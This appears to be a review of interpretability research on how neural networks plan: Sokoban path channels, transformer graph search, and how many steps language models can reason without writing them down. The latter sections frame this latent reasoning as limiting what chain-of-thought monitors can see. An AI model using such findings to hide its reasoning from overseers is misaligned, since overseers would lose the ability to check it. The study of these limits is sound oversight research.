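Bush and colleagues tested their edits on simple handmade levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another DRC(3,3) network and used levels from Boxoban's hard set. Their probe for box pushes predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. Since the median solution in the training set takes 30 steps, the stored plan can cover an entire level.

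Editing the plan for a box changed its next push to a chosen direction in 49.3% of cases. Some of the failures came from directions that would have left the box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. By the same lenient standard, edits to the agent's path worked in only 20.7% of cases, although such edits had been very effective in Bush and colleagues' levels. This is probably because those levels let the agent choose freely between two routes, while in ordinary levels the plan for the boxes determines much of where the agent goes.

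Taufeeque and colleagues also found that giving the network extra time, by having it stand still for six steps, raised the share of medium levels it solved from 76.6% to 81.3%. It newly solved 6.9% of the levels and newly failed 2.2%. In the levels that it solved only with extra time, it had previously pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. *Pacing Outside the Box*, the team's short account of the work, describes the network as greedy by default and extra thinking time as the remedy.

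The network often gains this time without any help. Near the start of a level, the agent may walk in a circle and return to the same square without touching a box. Each step costs 0.1 in reward and leaves the puzzle unchanged, so training should have removed this habit unless it was useful for something. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it gives the network time to improve its plan, and several results support them:

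- At the start of a circle, the plan was worse than at comparable moments in other levels. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 51% at these points and 68% elsewhere. It then improved by 0.96 points per step during circles and by 0.60 points otherwise.
- Six steps of standing still at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When the team replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
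- The team also trained networks that could choose to stand still at a lower cost than moving. The cheaper this was, the more often they did it, while the total time spent on circles and standing still stayed about the same.

Some circles are probably accidental. A probe for whether the agent is walking in a circle did poorly, so the network doesn't seem to represent this. Training may have favored weights that keep the agent away from the boxes while the plan is incomplete.

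A network can store a plan without being recurrent. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network without memory, and a probe predicted its box pushes 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The network built its plan from scratch before every move, mostly in its early and middle layers, and solved 59.4% of the medium levels.

A network with memory can spread its planning over several moves. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, 2026) used a probe like Bush and colleagues' to compare recurrent Sokoban networks with two and four layers per move. The four-layer network started with a more complete plan, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves and played almost equally well.

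Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They found no probe that could read a separate value for each plan. The number of extra steps a level required was also barely related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

### How the network builds a route

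Four members of the team then studied the same network's weights and reached a different conclusion. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that parts of the plan are visible without a probe. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, each laid out like the board. A *path channel* for pushes to the right, for example, is strongly active at squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right.

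Of the 96 channels, 59 are path channels. Of these, 20 represent box paths, 10 represent the agent's path, and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 include channels for object positions and the agent's next move, and 21 that the researchers could not interpret.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover the period from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan two different pushes from the same square. If one box has to move right from a square and another later has to move down from it, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is done. That information then moves to a short-term channel.

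The level below is a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. B is a box, T is its target, # is a wall and a dot is an empty square. The box can reach the target in six pushes by going either right and then down or down and then right. Each arrow shows which way the agent would push the box from that square.

```
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  B  →  →  ↓  .
.  ↓  #  #  ↓  .
.  ↓  #  #  ↓  .
.  →  →  →  T  .
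.  .  .  .  .  .
```

The network first creates short path segments at the box (B) and the target (T). Filters that detect the box activate the right channel at B and just to its right, and the down channel at B and just below it. Filters that detect the target activate the right channel to the left of T and the down channel above it.

*Plan extension kernels* then lengthen these segments. A kernel is a small grid of weights that sets how the activations around a square affect a channel's value at that square. In the down channel, a forward kernel passes activation to the square below, which extends the segment that starts at B. A backward kernel passes it to the square above, which extends the segment that ends at T. Other kernels pass activation between the down and right channels so that a route can turn. The turning kernels have smaller weights, so a segment normally continues straight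 as long as it can.

Each of these updates extends a segment by only one square, but the network has several channels for each direction in different layers, so a segment can grow by several squares before each move. On a 20×20 level, segments reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

Without a correction, the segment in the right channel would continue past T. Channels and filters that detect targets, boxes and walls prevent this by adding negative values where a segment should end.

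Negative values can also remove an entire route. Suppose the square directly above T were a wall. The route that goes right first would run into it, and the down channel would become negative there. The same kernels that extend routes would carry this negative value back along the route, one square at a time, and weaken the route until the other one replaced it.

In the level as drawn, nothing blocks either route, so the down and right channels are both active at B. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, while each reinforces itself. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. In simplified form, if d and r are the activations for down and right, one update gives

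d′ = a·d − b·r and r′ = a·r − b·d.

Each update multiplies the difference between the two activations by a + b, but their sum by only a − b. With a = 1.2 and b = 0.6 (values chosen for illustration), activations of 0.50 and 0.45 become 0.25 and −0.04 after three updates, so a small initial advantage is enough to eliminate the alternative.

In the paper's example, the down channel won during the second step because it reinforced itself more strongly than the right channel did. The extension kernels then spread the choice along the rest of the route.

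The network still has to turn the box's route into moves for the agent. One of its channels for the agent copies the down channel for boxes but shifts it up by one square, because the agent must stand above a box to push it down. Similar extension kernels find a path from the agent to the box. Four other channels pick out the move at the agent's current square, and another four spread it across the board for the output layers to read. Once the agent has moved, the filters detect its new position and delete the completed step from the plan.

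### Tests of the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next. They set the stored values of selected channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the observation alone. This removes the information stored in those channels from earlier steps but keeps what the network can compute immediately.

| Channels erased | Number | Drop in medium levels solved |
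|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The second and third rows cover the same number of channels, so the amount of the network erased does not explain the difference between them. The other channels still matter somewhat, and the paper suggests that some of them hold heuristics for choosing moves.

The team also edited channels to make the agent take a different action. They tested this on 10,000 moves and counted a move as a success if the edit could produce any of the alternative actions.

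| What the team edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels for the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions found by the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions found by the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence about planning, because those channels feed almost directly into the output. The results for the path channels are more informative. They score only slightly higher than the probe for boxes, with overlapping margins of error, but the improvement is much larger for the agent's path. The agent-path score is still low, partly because the agent channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included cases where it was.

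More specific interventions support the account of pruning and selection. On a 20×20 level, the network extended a route backward from the target until it hit a wall, then pruned it and found another. When the team made the negative values near that wall positive, the network kept a plan that went straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, they repeated this intervention wherever part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. It prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The lower figure makes sense because winner-takes-all inhibition also produces negative values in short-term channels. In a level with two equal routes, removing the weights between the down and right channels left both routes active.

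To check that the mechanism was not specific to one training run, the team examined four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random starting points. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the clear winner-takes-all pattern. In the original network, this pattern had formed after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. The check was less thorough than the original study because the team labeled the channels automatically, and on the original network the automatic labels only partly matched the manual ones.

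The researchers also used their understanding of the kernels to correct a failure. The original network could solve the 20×20 level but not the 30×30 or 40×40 versions, because its activations faded after 10 to 15 squares. It had trained only on small boards, where routes rarely need to be longer. The researchers multiplied the weights that update the memory by 1.2, without further training, and the network solved the 40×40 version. Its output layers can't handle a larger board, so they used a probe to read its actions. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but according to its detailed account, the plan got stuck in a loop and other activations became chaotic at that value.

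### Which parts of a search are present

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the network with four components that search algorithms have in common.

| Part of a search | What the network has |
|---|---|
| A representation of states | Positions of objects, with planned pushes stored at each square |
| A model of what actions do | Kernels that shift a path by one square, and negative values for impossible moves |
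| A rule for what to explore | Growth from boxes and targets at once, straight ahead before turning |
| A score for choosing a plan | The strength of competing path activations |

The network models actions only partially. A kernel that shifts activation down one square captures how a pushed box moves down one square, but the path channels do not contain a series of complete future boards. The network does represent alternatives at once, remove some and choose among the rest, which covers several of the substeps on Hudson's list.

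This also helps explain why the 2024 study found no search. Its probes looked for a separate value attached to each plan, but the strength of a path's activations seems to serve partly as its value. The talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* calls this "sort of a value function", though it also presents the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

The path activations act as a score for routes, but they do not encode a penalty for length, even though every step reduces the reward in training. The network usually chooses shorter routes because their segments have less distance to cover and connect first.

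Taufeeque and colleagues tested the effects of route length and timing separately by starting the network with two partial routes already in its memory. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each was two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, which arrived with stronger activation because it ran in a straight line. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. A search that minimized the total number of pushes would have chosen the shorter route both times. The network's value output does depend on length, probably because it counts the squares on the planned path, but the researchers did not find that this output determines which route the network chooses.

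The account also doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, which it sometimes does partway through a route to save walking. Small changes that should be irrelevant, such as moving the agent by one square, can change which plan the network follows. In one level from the 2024 study, the network keeps assigning two boxes to the same target. The agent pushes one box onto the target, then pushes it off to make room for the other, and repeats this indefinitely.

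## Small transformers that find paths by chaining simple steps

The Sokoban network lengthens its routes by running the same weights repeatedly. A transformer would have to learn the lengthening step separately in each layer, and *Clarifying mesa-optimization* expected that networks would not do this. Small transformers that find paths in graphs are a good test of that expectation because researchers can trace what each layer does.

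### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 nodes, and no node has more than two children. The prompt lists the edges in random order, followed by a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node without children. The model writes the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

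In the example below, A is the root, and every line leads to the right or downward, away from A.

```
A - B - D - G
|
C - F - H - I - J
|   |
E   K - L - M - N - O
        |
        P
```

Suppose the goal is J, so the first step from A has to be C, not B. Working forward would mean exploring both branches. The model learned to work backward from J, which is easier because every node has only one parent.

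For each edge from a parent I to its child J, the first layer copies information about I onto the token for J. It also copies the goal to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In later layers, *deduction heads* find the edge that leads to the newest node in the chain and add that edge's starting node.

| Layer | Edge used | Chain at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | J |
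| 2 | I to J | J, I |
| 3 | H to I | J, I, H |
| 4 | F to H | J, I, H, F |
| 5 | C to F | J, I, H, F, C |
| 6 | A to C | J, I, H, F, C, A |

The chain reaches A through C, so C is the next step. The model then runs again from C, where it has to climb only four edges.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if it is correct. If the head in layer 4 only writes the node three edges above the goal, its output should work just as well in another tree with the same node in that position. After such swaps, the model performed nearly as well as before on paths of up to five edges.

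Five layers of this network therefore contain copies of the same step, contrary to the expectation in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*. But the task makes the step unusually simple. Since each node has one parent, the network never has to compare options as it chains the steps, so the chain is not a search.

### Spare tokens and a rule against leaves

The path from A to O has seven edges, but a single chain can climb only five. The model can reach farther by running other chains in parallel on tokens it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these *register tokens*.

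Suppose that by layer 4 the main chain runs from O up to L, and a comma token holds a chain from L through K and F to C. Both chains contain L, so the next layer can join them by copying the second chain to the last token. This extends the main chain up three edges at once, and layer 6 can then add A.

A probe recovered the stored chains from the register tokens with an F1 score of 93%. When the team replaced the tokens' contents with those from another tree, the model's choices hardly changed if the goal was at most five edges away. When the goal was farther away, the replacement had a large effect, though the stored chains did not fully determine the choices.

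The last two layers also contain a heuristic that favors children with children of their own, because a child that is a leaf can't lead to a goal several steps away. For every edge that doesn't start at the current node, the heads raise the score of the node where the edge starts and lower the score of the node where it ends. They also lower the scores of nodes already on the path.

Suppose the model is at C, the goal is O, and each of these effects is worth one point. F gains two points from its edges to H and K, while the leaf E stays at zero. H gains one point and loses one, and J loses one. F has the highest score, although the heuristic has not checked whether F leads to O. At A, neither child is a leaf, so avoiding leaves doesn't help the model choose between them. The heuristic works best on long paths because few of the 16 nodes are left for side branches.

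The network fits the hybrid picture fairly well because it uses an exact procedure when the goal is close and combines stored chains with a heuristic when the goal is farther away. The detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upward, although preliminary observations suggest that the network uses similar mechanisms for other orders.

### Doubling the distance at each layer

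In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found a method that can cover distance much faster. Their transformer also had six layers with one head each. It received a directed graph without cycles, in which a node can have several parents, and had to name the next node on a path to the goal.

In this network, each node's token stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it. A layer extends the set by merging it with the set of a node at its edge. In the example tree, A first has its neighbor C, and merging with C's set adds F. By then, F's set contains K and L, so the next merge takes A as far as L. L's set now contains M, N and O, and a third merge brings in O, seven edges from A. (The model could also run the method backward, storing the nodes from which each node can be reached.)

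A method that climbed one edge per layer would cover 6 steps in six layers. Brinkmann and colleagues' main chain covers 5, because the first layer only prepares the edges. If all six layers doubled the distance, they would cover 2⁶ = 64 steps. Ma and Sojoudi's six-layer construction covers 9.

The figure of 64 is a theoretical limit. The inputs had room for at most 41 nodes and required looking at most 20 steps ahead, which five doublings can cover. The trained network also often merged smaller sets than the largest available. Saparov and colleagues point out that training did not push it to merge larger ones, since it had more layers than it needed. A version trained on distances of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 steps, but nothing longer.

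To identify the method, the team changed attention weights one at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then used patching to find what information each important weight depended on. Across 2,000 graphs, merging explained almost all of the trained networks' answers. The team did not find merging when they ran the same analysis on an untrained network. The trained networks may still use other methods or heuristics on some graphs.

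The network learned this method only from carefully chosen data. Random graphs rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did poorly at longer distances, even ones that had appeared in training. The team therefore built a training set in which all distances were equally common and simple cues did not help. A network trained on this set was nearly perfect on every kind of graph tested. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that training on next-token prediction fails to teach even Brinkmann and colleagues' backward method on star-shaped graphs.

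### Larger graphs and larger models

Saparov and colleagues then trained eight-layer networks on graphs of increasing size, with 14 runs per size and 236 million examples per run. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero.

Larger models did not solve this problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, they reached an early plateau sooner, but their size had no clear relation to how much training they needed to get past it. When models could write out their search one step at a time, three layers were enough for every graph size tested, but training still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples for this version but more computation overall.

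Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone would not give transformers robust search abilities. They are extrapolating from very small networks, and they acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently. They also suggest that looped transformers or a curriculum of gradually harder examples could help.

### Valid paths from two lookup tables

A model can also write valid paths without tracing them first. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on paths through a fixed graph of 100 to 500 nodes. The prompt contains only a start and a target, so the model has to store the graph in its weights.

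An ideal method for this task needs two tables. The entry A(i, k) is 1 if an edge leads from node i to node k, and R(t, k) is 1 if k can reach the target t. From node i, the method moves to any node k for which both entries are 1, and repeats this until it reaches t. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one head can implement it. In their simplified model, the probability of choosing k is proportional to

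exp( M(i, k) + V(t, k) ),

where training makes the learned weights M and V resemble the two tables. When the team examined trained one-layer transformers, they found weights that matched the graph's edges and attention that went almost entirely to the target.

At each step, the model looks up whether node k appeared on the way to the target t in a training path. It uses this heuristic in place of lookahead, without working out where the step leads, which makes it an example of what Millidge calls amortized optimization. The result looks like planning because every step depends on the target and the path avoids dead ends.

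The method fails when the model has to combine known paths. Suppose the training data contains only the paths 1→2→3, 3→4→5 and 1→6→7. Let M and V be 5 for every connection in the data and 0 otherwise. When the model has to go from 1 to 3, it assigns node 2 a probability of 98.7%, because node 2 is both a neighbor of 1 and a node seen on the way to 3.

To get from 1 to 5, the model has to join the first two paths. The neighbors of 1 are 2 and 6, but the only nodes recorded for target 5 are 4 and 5. No node is in both groups, so the model gives each of the four a probability of about 25%. Only node 2 is correct, and nodes 4 and 5 aren't directly connected to 1.

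Training reinforces this gap. If t appears as a target but k is never the next node on a path to it, gradient descent keeps lowering V(t, k), even if k can reach t. In the experiments, the weights for true but unobserved connections were almost the same as those for impossible ones. Accuracy was usually much lower when the training data did not show the start node or any of its neighbors reaching the target. Adding layers and heads did not remove the problem.

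Saparov and colleagues' network performs the step missing here by merging the set of nodes reachable from one node with the set reachable from another. Its graph is given in the prompt, while *ALPINE* tests connections that the model has to learn during training.

### Arithmetic with overlapping rules

Models can also use simple steps without chaining them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four language models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and found that they use a "bag of heuristics".

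In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 middle and late layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough to explain most of the model's performance on one arithmetic operation. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number.

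Each rule adds only a little support, but their overlap can single out the answer. For example, if three rules support results between 150 and 180, results between 140 and 165, and results ending in 8, only 158 gets support from all three.

To test whether the model uses these rules, the team switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on prompts to which the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other prompts fell by less. The model could still answer many of the affected prompts because other rules remained. The prompts it ordinarily got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct number slightly less support, so the mistakes did not come from a lack of matching rules.

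The team chose the rule types by looking for patterns that people can recognize, so the model's categories may be different. The models also read each of these numbers as a single token, which makes the digit-by-digit methods taught in school hard to apply. Models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

### Telling a chain from a set of shortcuts

One test for chaining is to change an intermediate result and see whether the later steps follow from the new value. With goal J in the example tree, layer 3 adds H to the chain. If a researcher replaced H with M, a chained procedure should continue with L in layer 4 and K in layer 5. In a bag of heuristics, changing one rule would shift support for some answers but would not produce a particular sequence of new results.

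Brinkmann and colleagues' swaps were a weaker version of this test, because they replaced a node with the same node from another tree. The swaps show what the heads write, but not how later layers respond to a different node. Nikankin and colleagues found partial losses of accuracy, as one would expect if the model used many overlapping rules.

Errors on unfamiliar inputs also help to distinguish a chain from a shortcut. A chain should fail beyond a distance set by the number of layers, while a shortcut fails wherever its usual cue is misleading, even at short distances. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a three-layer transformer solved every three-step problem, but only 46.1% of four-step and 25.1% of five-step problems. This fits the paper's prediction that a chain would complete four steps only if the facts came in a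 suitable order.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of a model learning a shortcut. They trained two-layer transformers to judge which nodes in a random graph are connected by a path. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs but failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. A shortage of layers can't explain the failure. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle distances of up to 3^L, so two layers are enough for the 9 steps from one end of a chain to the other.

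Training had instead favored a shortcut that treats two nodes as connected if both have many edges. This usually works in random graphs, but it fails if the graph consists of two separate groups, with every node linked to all the others in its group.

The simplified transformer learned a mixture of both methods. One part of its weights passes information along edges, while the other counts edges across the whole graph. Training graphs with distances beyond the model's limit strengthen the second part, because the first can't solve them. When Ye and colleagues removed these graphs from the training data, standard two-layer transformers also learned to solve the two-chain graphs. A few graphs beyond the limit did no harm, but the data had to include distances right up to it. The training data can therefore affect whether the same architecture learns a procedure or a shortcut.

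Two papers from 2026 examine how transformers learn to explore a graph and backtrack from dead ends. In the two-layer model that Ma and Sojoudi trained, one head favors unvisited children of the current node. The other lowers the score of the node the model came from, so the model turns back only when no unvisited child is left. The model learned this from a single type of graph and could then search random graphs with 16 nodes, though the researchers had set the first layer by hand. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for an agent that trains on trees of depth 1 and then depth 2, after which it can search deeper trees. Both models search over many forward passes, so they don't have to fit the backtracking into one.

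## How many steps language models can plan without writing them down

Small transformers can trace long paths in one forward pass if their training data prepares them for it. Language models rarely get such preparation, but they can write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* (CoT) before they answer. How far they can plan without one matters for oversight, since a person monitoring a model can read only what it writes. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, April 2026) measured this latent planning with path-finding problems that offer no shortcuts.

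### Star graphs and a strict test

A *star graph* has a center and several branches of equal length. This one has three branches of three nodes each, with node 5 at the center.

```
    7 - 2 - 9
  /
5 - 1 - 8 - 4
  \
    3 - 6 - 0
```

The model receives the edges in random order (8 4, 7 2, 5 3 and so on), along with the center and a target at the end of one branch. If the target is 4, the correct answer is 1, the first node on the way there. The model can't identify the right branch from the nodes near the center alone, because nodes 7, 1 and 3 each have two neighbors and start branches of the same length, and the labels are random in every graph. The model has to link 4 to 8 and 8 to 1, or follow all three branches outward until one reaches 4.

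Xu and colleagues count this as a depth of three, the number of edges between the center and the target. They left out graphs of depth two, where the answer is simply the target's neighbor.

A model that picks one of the k neighbors of the center at random is right 1/k of the time. The paper therefore converts accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Random guessing gives a skill of 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.40 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

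To count as planning at a given depth, a model must get a score that random guessing would match at most once in 100,000 tries. On 100 test graphs, this takes 72 correct answers if the graphs have two branches and 26 if they have ten. The test used graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and a model needed to pass at just one of these branch counts, so it could qualify while getting most answers wrong.

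### The depths that models reached

Xu and colleagues trained a new copy of each model for every combination of depth and number of branches, using only graphs of that kind. The only feedback was the correct first node. OpenAI does not let outsiders fine-tune GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested it with prompts and switched off its hidden reasoning.

| Model | Training graphs per setting | Greatest depth above chance |
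|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, no examples in the prompt | None | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, three examples in the prompt | None | 7 |

GPT-4o is vastly larger than the small transformer, which has eight layers and 1.6 million parameters, but it solved graphs only two levels deeper. Giving the small transformer 16 or 32 layers, more attention heads or wider activations did not help. Larger models did handle many branches better. Qwen 2.5-7B perfectly solved graphs of depth three with ten branches, while the small transformer failed on them. GPT-4o also solved these 31-node graphs but failed on 13-node graphs of depth six, so the number of nodes was not the obstacle.

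These whole-number limits are approximate. At depth five, Qwen 3-32B was almost perfect with four or five branches but no better than guessing with two, three or ten, so luck in training probably affected the results. GPT-4o trained on only 100 graphs per setting. GPT-5.4 without examples failed the test at depth six for every number of branches, but its average skill there was 0.19, which guessing would almost never produce over five sets of 100 graphs.

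### Discovering a procedure and carrying it out

Training went through two stages. The model first learned the heuristic of naming any neighbor of the center, which raised its accuracy to 1/k. In successful runs, accuracy later jumped to nearly 100%. In unsuccessful runs of the small transformer, accuracy on new graphs stayed at 1/k while the network memorized the training graphs. With ten branches, the small transformer did not complete even the first stage. The fine-tuned language models always completed it, and any failures came in the second stage.

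The second stage is hard to learn because partial progress doesn't reduce the loss. With five branches, a model that guesses uniformly among the center's neighbors has a loss of ln 5, or about 1.61. If it learns to trace two edges back from a target six edges away, it still can't identify which neighbor lies on the target's branch, so its loss stays at 1.61 and gradient descent does not reinforce the partial chain. If the training data also contained short branches, tracing two edges would sometimes be enough, and the model could build longer chains from there.

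Xu and colleagues use this to reconcile two earlier results. In 2024, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan reported that transformers trained to predict the next token fail completely on star graphs. A model trained to write the whole path can get most of it right without learning to choose the branch, because after the first node, each node has only one unvisited neighbor. Saparov and colleagues' networks, by contrast, learned to look many steps ahead when trained on a mixture of short and long distances. Xu and colleagues conclude that transformers can carry out a long chain of steps, but often don't learn one from final answers alone. They also found that the failure on star graphs is only partial at shallow depths, which Bachmann and Nagarajan had not examined.

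The paper's other experiments support the distinction. Language models trained on graphs of depth six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. Models trained only on depth five still beat chance at depth eight, although their performance fell as the graphs got deeper. (The abstract gives eight as the limit, but the main text implies nine for GPT-4o.) These models could evidently carry out a procedure at depths where training had failed to teach it.

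Open-weight language models trained to write out the path from the target back to the center learned to solve graphs of depth 20 within about 20 training updates. The small transformer also improved greatly but still failed in some settings with many branches.

The team then tried to train the small transformer to do the written steps internally. For the graph above, it would first learn to write "4 8 1", then only "8 1", and finally just "1". This raised the greatest depth it could plan from three to six on graphs with two branches. With three or more branches, it still failed beyond depth three, so discovering the strategy was not its only problem. Graphs with two branches may also be a special case, because a model can follow one branch and choose the other if it doesn't find the target.

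It is less certain how the models solve the graphs. When the small transformer solved graphs with at least three branches, its attention concentrated on the path between the target and the center, and moved toward the center in later layers. This looks like the backward chain in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network, but Xu and colleagues did not patch activations to test whether the answer depends on this attention pattern.

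The fine-tuned language models' mistakes also suggest a backward chain. On graphs deeper than those in training, the models often named a node partway along the correct branch. Such nodes made up 95% of the errors of Qwen 2.5-7B, which was trained at depth three. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how many steps the model can carry out. But this model was trained only on branches of one length, so it may instead have learned to go back a fixed number of edges.

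### Mathematics problems answered at once

Star graphs are artificial, so tasks that language models meet in ordinary use are a useful comparison. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, December 2025) tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems that they had to answer immediately. Better-known collections were unsuitable because Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% on them however hard the problems were, which suggests that it had memorized answers.

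On the new set, Opus 4.5 scored 45%. Its score rose to 51% when the prompt either repeated the problem five times or counted from 1 to 300 after it. With repeats, the model solved about half of the problems that, by its own estimates, would take a strong high school student three to four minutes.

Counting to 300 gives the model more tokens on which to compute in parallel, but no extra layers or information about the problem. Spare commas held extra chains in Brinkmann and colleagues' network in much the same way. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Greenblatt did not examine the models' internals. The method doesn't help every model: on generated arithmetic problems, ten repeats raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.8% to 59.8% but left GPT-4's at about 11%.

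### Chains of remembered facts

To answer a *multi-hop question*, a model must find one fact and use it to look up another. An example is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Greenblatt (January 2026) built a set of such questions for *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. Always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

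| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini include the benefit of counting to 300. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, though there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

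Most of the difficulty comes from having to do the steps in order. Opus 4.5 correctly added two remembered numbers, such as a person's age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, 85.7% of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, its score fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. A model can recall the two numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum.

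Opus 4.5 did much better when it didn't have to recall the facts. Greenblatt put a table of possible answers for each hop into the prompt and repeated the prompt several times. The model then answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

Whether a model can combine two facts it knows also depends on how it learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing anything down, the models could combine an invented fact with one they already knew, but not two invented facts.

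### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, researchers measured a large improvement in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on tasks that it had to answer without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on 37 sets of these tasks and puts the model's *time horizon* at probably 15 to 40 minutes. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks on which it succeeds half the time.

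This estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, which left too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. A direct fit to the 31 sets with short answers gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got about 19 minutes. When a commenter asked what justified that assumption, one of the researchers replied that the direct fit is uninformative too, and that Astra already does badly on some short tasks.

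| Task | Astra's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lookups with up to ten hops | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 77% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle with arithmetic clues) | 15% |

Time horizons for individual sets ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a monitoring task. A time horizon also doesn't measure the number of serial steps, since a person may spend half an hour on work that a network can do in parallel or recall from training.

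Rohan Subramani's post *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) counts steps more directly. It compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on 24 questions written for the comparison. One question leads from a river to the national capital farthest downstream, then to that capital's airport, and then to the inventor the airport is named after. The answer is the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Subramani varied the starting point.

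| The question starts from | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Astra can surely recall that Einstein was born in Ulm, but having to do so first cut its score from 62% to 20%. Some links were harder than others: replacing Ulm with the Danube made little difference, while naming the capital removed the remaining errors. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Each model gave only 20 to 50 answers per question, and Astra may have found some answers without taking every step.

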